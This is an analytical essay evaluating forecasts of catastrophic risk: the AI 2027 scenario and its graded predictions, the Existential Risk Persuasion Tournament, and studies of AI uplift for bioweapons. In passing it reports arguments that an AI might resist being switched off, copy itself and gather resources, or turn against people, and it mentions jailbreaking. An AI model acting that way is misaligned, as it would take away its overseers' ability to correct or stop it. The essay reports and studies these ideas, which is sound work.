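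The team wrote the story one period at a time through to the end, then discarded the draft and started again. They ran about 25 role-played exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Separate supporting papers forecast computing power, the date of automated programming, the speed of the later stages, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. Unlike most scenario planners, the team said they aimed for "predictive accuracy", though they called the story one of many possible futures.

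*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 protects against an amateur with $1,000, and level 5 against a leading state that spends up to $1 billion and employs about 1,000 people. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in late 2024, largely because so many employees could access the models, and expected leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026. In the scenario, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best American system in early 2027, and the company and the government then need about a year to reach level 5.

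Research secrets are harder to protect, because employees can carry them in their heads. Dean estimates that they take up about a millionth as much data as the weights, though the sizes given, a kilobyte and two terabytes, imply a ratio of two billion. To estimate the number of spies, Dean started from the rate in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and assumed that 0.5% of employees with access to secrets leak them, rising to 1% in 2026. Dean also used anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. Readers can therefore trace where the numbers came from, which they could not do with the Lugar Survey, but a base rate from one wartime project is still a weak basis for an estimate.

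### How the first predictions fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario. For each quantitative prediction, the team estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
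| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its closest American rival | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the team wrote, and the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, but the score rose by 2.5. The team thought most of the scenario's descriptions were on schedule, including AI agents that impressed in demonstrations but failed in ordinary use, though it admitted that some of the descriptions had been easy to predict.

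The 65% depends on how the team averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team first averaged within categories to stop these from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. One result also depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress in the length of programming task that AI could complete reliably ran at 66% of the pace shown on a graph the team had published, but the graph contained an error. The same progress was 104% of the pace their model implied.

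Outsiders' assessments were similar or more favourable. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader of the scenario put events in autumn 2025 about one month behind it and considered every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. That is hard to reconcile with the programming score. In *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent reviewer counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, but only 14 of these were confirmed. The reviewer writes that most capability predictions were running late but marks just four predictions as behind, so many of the late ones are presumably among the 13 labelled "emerging".

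The same reviewer thought the security risks were arriving early, citing mainly the thousands of flaws found by Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview. The story has a comparably skilled AI hacker in early 2027, which would make its prediction about a year late. FutureSearch instead compared the model with a passage set in late 2025, in which an AI becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to program. That comparison would make the story a few months early. FutureSearch's reviewer acknowledged that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, and some of the parallels are loose. For example, officials in the story push safety-minded individuals out of the leading laboratory, whereas in February 2026 the US defence secretary designated a whole company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk.

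### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story for general readers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and changing it would have been a nuisance. The most likely year can fall well before the median when the probability of later dates is spread over decades.

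During 2025 the team's dates moved later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that can fully replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and that of Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster on the team, was early 2032. Press coverage included the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team moved Kokotajlo's date earlier again, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because the length of programming task AI could manage was doubling every four months rather than the five and a half they had assumed. FutureSearch, which had forecast 2032 from the beginning, moved only to 2031.

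The largest revision came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the team calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.4 across the range that METR considered plausible, so the five-month lead is uncertain. Everyone on the team now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

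Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their own statistical model, the probability of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%. The 2025 story was therefore closer to events than the more careful model they built later. This is one case, and the story's main events are still to come, but it is a reason not to assume that more elaborate modelling makes a forecast better calibrated.

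### The value and cost of dates

*AI 2027* dated its predictions, so within ten months its authors could see that they had overestimated test scores and underestimated revenue. They could also revise their timeline. If the world was moving at 65% of the predicted speed, the intelligence explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. Brundage and colleagues had no comparable predictions to revise. They predicted that malicious use would grow along with the general use of AI, which was very likely to be true, and did not estimate by how much.

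Critics can also bet against a forecast that gives dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media Reactions Criticism*, the researcher Jan Kulveit staked $800 against the team's $100 that the story would prove less accurate by April 2028 than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021. At those odds, Kulveit would have to be right at least eight times in nine to avoid losing money. One member of the team nevertheless complained that they were practically giving Kulveit the money, which suggests less confidence than the story conveys.

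When a scenario gives a date, readers remember the date and forget the uncertainty around it. In November 2025 the AI 2027 team had to add a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Each revision looked like a retreat or a vindication, though most were within the original range. A government that rewrote its plans after every update would have relaxed in late 2025 and hurried in 2026. The 2018 report's explanation of why automation makes targeted fraud cheaper stayed useful because it didn't depend on when the tools arrived.

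### Vivid stories and chains of uncertain steps

Details that make a scenario less probable often make it more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion supplied a cause, which made the story easier to believe. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, because a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

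*AI 2027* is open to the same criticism. Suppose its plot needs five things to happen: AI automates programming by 2027, this speeds up research enormously, China steals the best model, the rivals refuse to slow down, and the resulting AI turns against people. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who finds every chapter plausible may finish the story thinking it more likely than not. The 70% figures are illustrative, but the multiplication applies whatever the true numbers are.

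Writing one period at a time can add a further error, because picking the likeliest next step each time doesn't always produce the likeliest story. For example, event A might have a 60% chance and four equally likely sequels, while event B has a 40% chance and only one possible sequel. An author who always picks the likeliest next step would choose A and end with a story that has a 15% chance, while the story that begins with B has a 40% chance. Starting again from scratch, as the team did, gives the writers an opportunity to notice this error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

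Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they never claimed the whole plot was probable, and compare their work to the US military's war games over Taiwan. They argue that writing out the whole story exposes questions that a list of separate forecasts would hide, and sometimes shows that a possibility is less likely than it seemed. They also point to a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Its success is some evidence that detailed stories can be accurate, but people still discuss it largely because it turned out well.

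The reply is strongest when applied to the danger in general. The theft by China in the example is not essential to a catastrophe, and leaving it out raises the chance from 17% to 24%. Other routes to the same outcome would raise it further. The steps may also make one another more likely. If automated programming made each later step 90% likely, the five together would have a 46% chance. Readers can't get these adjustments from the narrative, which follows one path at a time, and must look to the separate forecasts, which far fewer people read.

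## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked people to put probabilities on many paths to catastrophe, whereas *AI 2027* follows one. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised the tournament. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions shows whose forecasts for the end of the century to believe.

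### Participants, stages and rewards

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's companion article on AI reverses these numbers, but this must be a mistake, because its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

The superforecasters had earned that label in the Good Judgment Project or finished at the top of later contests. The institute looked for experts by advertising, contacting university departments and laboratories, and approaching organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

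Karger described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster and expert teams and asked them to revise again, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

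All participants answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The institute counts 172 questions in all. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59, presumably by counting a question asked about several years only once.

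The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside for accuracy bonuses on the short-range questions in 2024 and 2030, which it would calculate with a scoring rule of the same kind as the Brier score.

### Paying for forecasts of 2100

A bonus payable in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters in 2022, so the organisers asked participants for their own probability of each distant risk and for predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' answers. They could score these predictions immediately by comparing them with what each group had said. This method, called reciprocal scoring, measures a skill called intersubjective accuracy.

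According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if every team has to guess what the others will say, and each expects the others to aim for the truth, the best guess about the others is also the best guess about the world. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions with checkable answers. They split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The first received no reward for accuracy, the second was paid for being close to the truth, and the third was paid for being close to what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first.

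That is good evidence that the method works when the target group is accurate. It is weaker evidence for using the method to forecast extinction, where nobody knows whether the target group is right. Suppose an expert puts the risk from AI at 10% but expects superforecasters to say 1%. The expert earns most by predicting 1% and has no financial reason to think harder about the 10%. Karger accepts that the method depends entirely on which group people have to predict, and says this is why the organisers also asked for unpaid personal beliefs. The institute mainly reports those beliefs, so the tournament's best-known estimates carried no direct reward for accuracy.

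Participants who were good at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all experts. Hadshar gives a reason to be cautious about preferring the lower figures. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often talk to each other, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. The best fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

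### The estimates

The table gives each group's median probability for 2100. For a single cause, the experts are the specialists in that field.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
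| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters in every row, and the gap was much wider for extinction than for catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone.

Experts did not give higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk. Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1%, slightly above the biology experts' 0.85%. The groups agreed most closely on risks with a historical record, which suggests that the gap on other risks comes from how people estimate without one.

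Some of the expert medians come from small groups. About 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens in separate surveys instead of the main tournament, because their funders feared that written discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey, so the 1% median for engineered pathogens is the middle one of seven answers.

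The disagreement about AI was mostly about its consequences. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and experts expected one in 2046. But experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) The assumption reduced the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about the technology's arrival don't explain most of it.

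In their written arguments about AI, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, that people would defend themselves, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that people would hand over control to AI for efficiency, that a system might act first to avoid being switched off, and that it might only need to succeed once. Yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

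### Four months of debate

The debate changed few minds. Superforecasters lowered their estimated probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.5% to 0.38%, and experts lowered theirs from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio between the estimates fell from 12 to about 8. Almost all the movement came from the experts, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' estimate.

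Even this may overstate how much people were persuaded. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change was statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they weren't, because participants argued in teams. He added that news during those months could also have reassured the experts. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts matter for measuring how much people changed their minds but not much for the final estimates, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

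Karger thought some of the participants' exchanges were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the probabilities in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinions, not evidence. Participants also complained about the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasons for the original forecast had faded from memory, and another would have preferred calls to comment threads.

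Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. People who carefully updated on the evidence should have moved closer together, but those looking for support for their existing views had less reason to. Looking for such support is easier on distant questions, where forecasters don't risk being embarrassed by the result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

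Poor engagement could also explain the disagreement, so the organisers tested this in 2023. They had 22 people, half very concerned about AI and half sceptical, spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they barely converged. Karger concludes that participants understood each other's arguments by the end and still disagreed. Nobody can rule out that 1,000 hours would have brought the groups closer, but more discussion of the same kind does not look promising.

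### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the clearest errors were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. Three were language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025.

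| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four results better than the superforecasters did, but still poorly. If each result were treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The four results also amount to fewer than four separate tests, because one wave of progress in language models produced them all.

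Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were again more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts are therefore hard to credit entirely to expertise, because a general expectation of rapid change would have produced the same pattern.

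### The bioweapons questions

The tournament included 14 questions about biological risks. Several were about how many times something would happen by 2050, so a few years without such an event establish little. Because the source of an outbreak is often disputed, the organisers allowed fractions. If a panel later gives a 30% chance that a pathogen escaped from a laboratory, that outbreak counts as 0.3 of an escape. With a similar rule, Rees and Pinker would not have had to settle their bet as all or nothing.

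| Median forecast, up to 2050 | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attacks killing at least 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| State attacks killing at least 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state attacks killing at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| State attacks killing at least 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Countries thought to have a bioweapons programme | 7 | 10.5 |

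No terrorist group has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and only one government, Japan during its war in China, is thought to have done so in the twentieth century. Both the superforecasters and the experts nevertheless expected attacks that deadly. At a steady rate, one expected non-state attack by 2050 implies about a 30% chance of an attack in any ten years, and two imply about 50%. The arms-control specialists Lugar surveyed in 2005 gave a median of 20% over ten years for a bioterrorist attack that needed to cause only "numerous fatalities". The superforecasters, who were usually more cautious, were therefore more pessimistic about bioterrorism than these specialists. Some participants may have rounded up to a whole number, since a median of exactly one looks like a default answer.

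No biological weapon is publicly known to have killed 1,000 people since the tournament. This favours the lower forecasts only slightly, because both groups' forecasts made such an outcome likely. For state and non-state attacks combined, the superforecasters' forecast of two events by 2050 implies about an 83% chance that none would occur by mid-2025, and the experts' forecast of 3.4 implies about 72%.

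The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050, but they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (over 80 million people) within some five-year period, and a 1% chance that one would cause extinction by 2100. The later deadline explains part of the difference. Williams suggests that some participants did not connect their overall estimates with the routes to disaster, or had in mind routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If participants did not make that connection, the headline figures for biological risk reflect general worry more than calculation.

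For natural pathogens, participants started from a historical base rate. Most teams put the annual chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35%, which would give a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. They then lowered that figure, citing modern medicine and faster vaccines. The median forecast was 8.14% among biology experts and 3.63% among superforecasters, who had cut the historical figure to about a sixth based on argument alone.

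### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

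The parity is an average across subjects on which the groups made different mistakes, so it does not mean that they would do equally well on each subject. In 2022, a government seeking a forecast of AI progress would have done better to ask the experts, although it could not have known this at the time.

Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend in a straight line. The institute says these rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that move slowly. The rules could not have predicted an abrupt change, which is what warnings of new threats are for, but most things do not change abruptly in any given three years.

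Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters did. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not trend extrapolation. The Johns Hopkins disease polls found a similar benefit. Taking the median could not help much on AI progress, because most errors were in the same direction.

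The most important result for catastrophic risk is that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of risk by 2100. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant.

Forecasting tournaments are persuasive because someone who has been right about elections and oil prices has earned some trust about the next war. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it, so a record on other questions is the only evidence of a forecaster's skill. In this tournament, the accurate forecasters did not cluster near either the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk or the experts' 6%, so their record gives a government no reason to favor either figure. This means that neither the superforecasters' reputation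 nor the experts' better forecasts about AI can settle the disagreement.

Clancy's paper uses the tournament's forecasts to assess whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of misuse, and the results depend heavily on which group's forecasts go into the calculation. Karger advises running such calculations with both sets of numbers. A policy that looks right either way is fairly safe to adopt, while one that depends on choosing between 0.38% and 3% needs more thought.

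The lack of correlation might mean that the two kinds of forecasting need different skills, but the test was also weak. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of anyone's ability, and noise can hide a real correlation. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried also had nearly the same median forecasts on short-range questions. People who make the same prediction for 2024 get the same score, whatever they think about 2100. Karger had expected this before the results came in and compared it to the start of a curve, where slow and explosive growth look alike.

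The 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical participants suggests that better questions may not help much. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that would change each side's mind, and asked by how much. Even the best of these was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two sides. If an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off, the sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

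The organisers' main reply to complaints that few questions have resolved is that critics should wait for the next set, which resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, a much longer range than the Good Judgment Project covered but still far short of 2100.

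### Who the experts were, and what a small number means

Critics have said that the expert group was unlikely to represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students. People who think extinction is worth studying are also more likely to volunteer for a tournament about it. Betts suspected similar self-selection among the proliferation specialists in Lugar's survey.

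The organisers mostly accept this. Williams added a warning after a reader raised the point. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and would now draw them from a defined list, but also points out that selection can work in both directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters refused to join because they thought the risks were not real, so those who took part may be more worried than superforecasters in general. The experts' estimates were also close to those in earlier surveys, but this is only partly reassuring because those surveys may have drawn on the same sort of people.

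More fundamentally, people's estimates of very small probabilities may not mean much. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, roughly between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed them a list of eight or ten rare events, such as being killed by lightning, with their true probabilities, and asked again. The medians fell to one in 15 million and one in 30 million. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

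A member of the institute's staff, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. One reader answered that the public's estimates had dropped by almost a factor of a million, so a much weaker effect could still change the results enormously. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

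## Forecasts of AI assistance with biological weapons

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about engineered pathogens and AI separately. By 2025 many specialists were more worried about the combination, especially about language models helping people without scientific training do work that used to need a virologist. Researchers call the improvement in a person's success from access to an AI system "uplift". The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since surveyed experts and superforecasters twice about AI and biological risk. Respondents to the first survey expected AI to improve on a virology test much more slowly than it did, and those in the second greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

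### The 2025 expert study

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

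The panel was better qualified than the tournament's 14 biology experts, most of whom were graduate students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the panel had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some panelists had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

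The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about 14% over ten years, if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other assumptions raised it by a similar amount. The generalists gave similar answers.

Nobody can check these estimates soon, because the chance of 2028 passing without such an epidemic is almost the same under either figure. The baseline also depends on how the question is asked. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for attacks killing at least 100,000 people added up to 0.19 attacks by 2050. That is about 0.7% a year, more than twice the later baseline, even though it excludes laboratory accidents.

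The experts thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required leading models to be proprietary, companies protected them against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. These measures are demanding because they require companies to keep the weights of leading models private and several governments to pass laws.

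It is also hard to see why the experts forecast a slightly higher risk if AI scored highly on a written test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts actually managed to make a virus (1.25%), since a high score only suggests that AI might help someone make one. The difference may be noise in the two medians. Some experts may also have thought that a model with such a high score would help trained scientists.

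### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in the study is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write its 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time. Virologists averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI and colleagues.

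Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to measure how well such teams did, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of them by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably passed another of the 13 thresholds, for long written answers about creating biological threats.

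Forecasters could have predicted this from the trend. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold in that time, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The tournament's participants had also underestimated AI progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests.

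The early result should also have raised the experts' estimates of risk. Suppose one person held all the median views, putting the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the threshold by early 2026. That person could give an early pass at most a one-in-five chance, and should raise their estimate to about 1.5% once it happened. Yet when the institute surveyed a new panel later in 2025, after Williams and colleagues had published their findings, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members, and its question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that people change their minds as much as their conditional forecasts imply.

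### The Active Site trial

A written test cannot show whether a beginner could use AI's advice at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran to find out. Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

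The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They received goals but no instructions. The companies' extra safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

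Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded in all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing human cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%). None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, though the one for growing cells was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

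The trial had too few successes to give a precise answer. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. When they split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI got further on 21 of them. On this evidence, mid-2025 AI probably helped beginners a little and almost certainly did not triple their success rate.

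### Forecasts of the trial

Before anyone knew the trial's results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks, from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. It also shows the rates Active Site assumed when planning the trial.

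| Source | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the AI group was far too high. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes, but there were four. The forecast for the other group was much closer, with nine successes predicted and five observed, a difference that could be due to chance. Active Site's own assumptions were less accurate than the panel's. It chose a sample of about 75 people per group because it expected success to be common. Because success was rare, the trial was too small to measure a modest effect.

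The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the virologists knew the work best. But there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The closest to significance was the difference between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success (p = 0.065). Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew random samples from their respondents. In just over three-quarters of the draws, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Of the 15 most accurate respondents on a wider set of 12 questions, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

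Most of the superforecasters' advantage came from expecting beginners to fail, not from judging AI's contribution better. The virologists seem mainly to have underestimated how hard their work is for newcomers. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a ratio of two medians need not match any individual's view. Hong and colleagues' model estimates an increase of about a third for the three core tasks, though with a wide range.

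The tournament's superforecasters had done worse than its experts on AI test scores because they expected too little progress. A general tendency to forecast small changes would explain both results, since it would make forecasts less accurate when change is fast, as it was for test scores, and more accurate when change is slow. The trial is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters understand biological risk better than specialists.

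### Changes in the risk estimates

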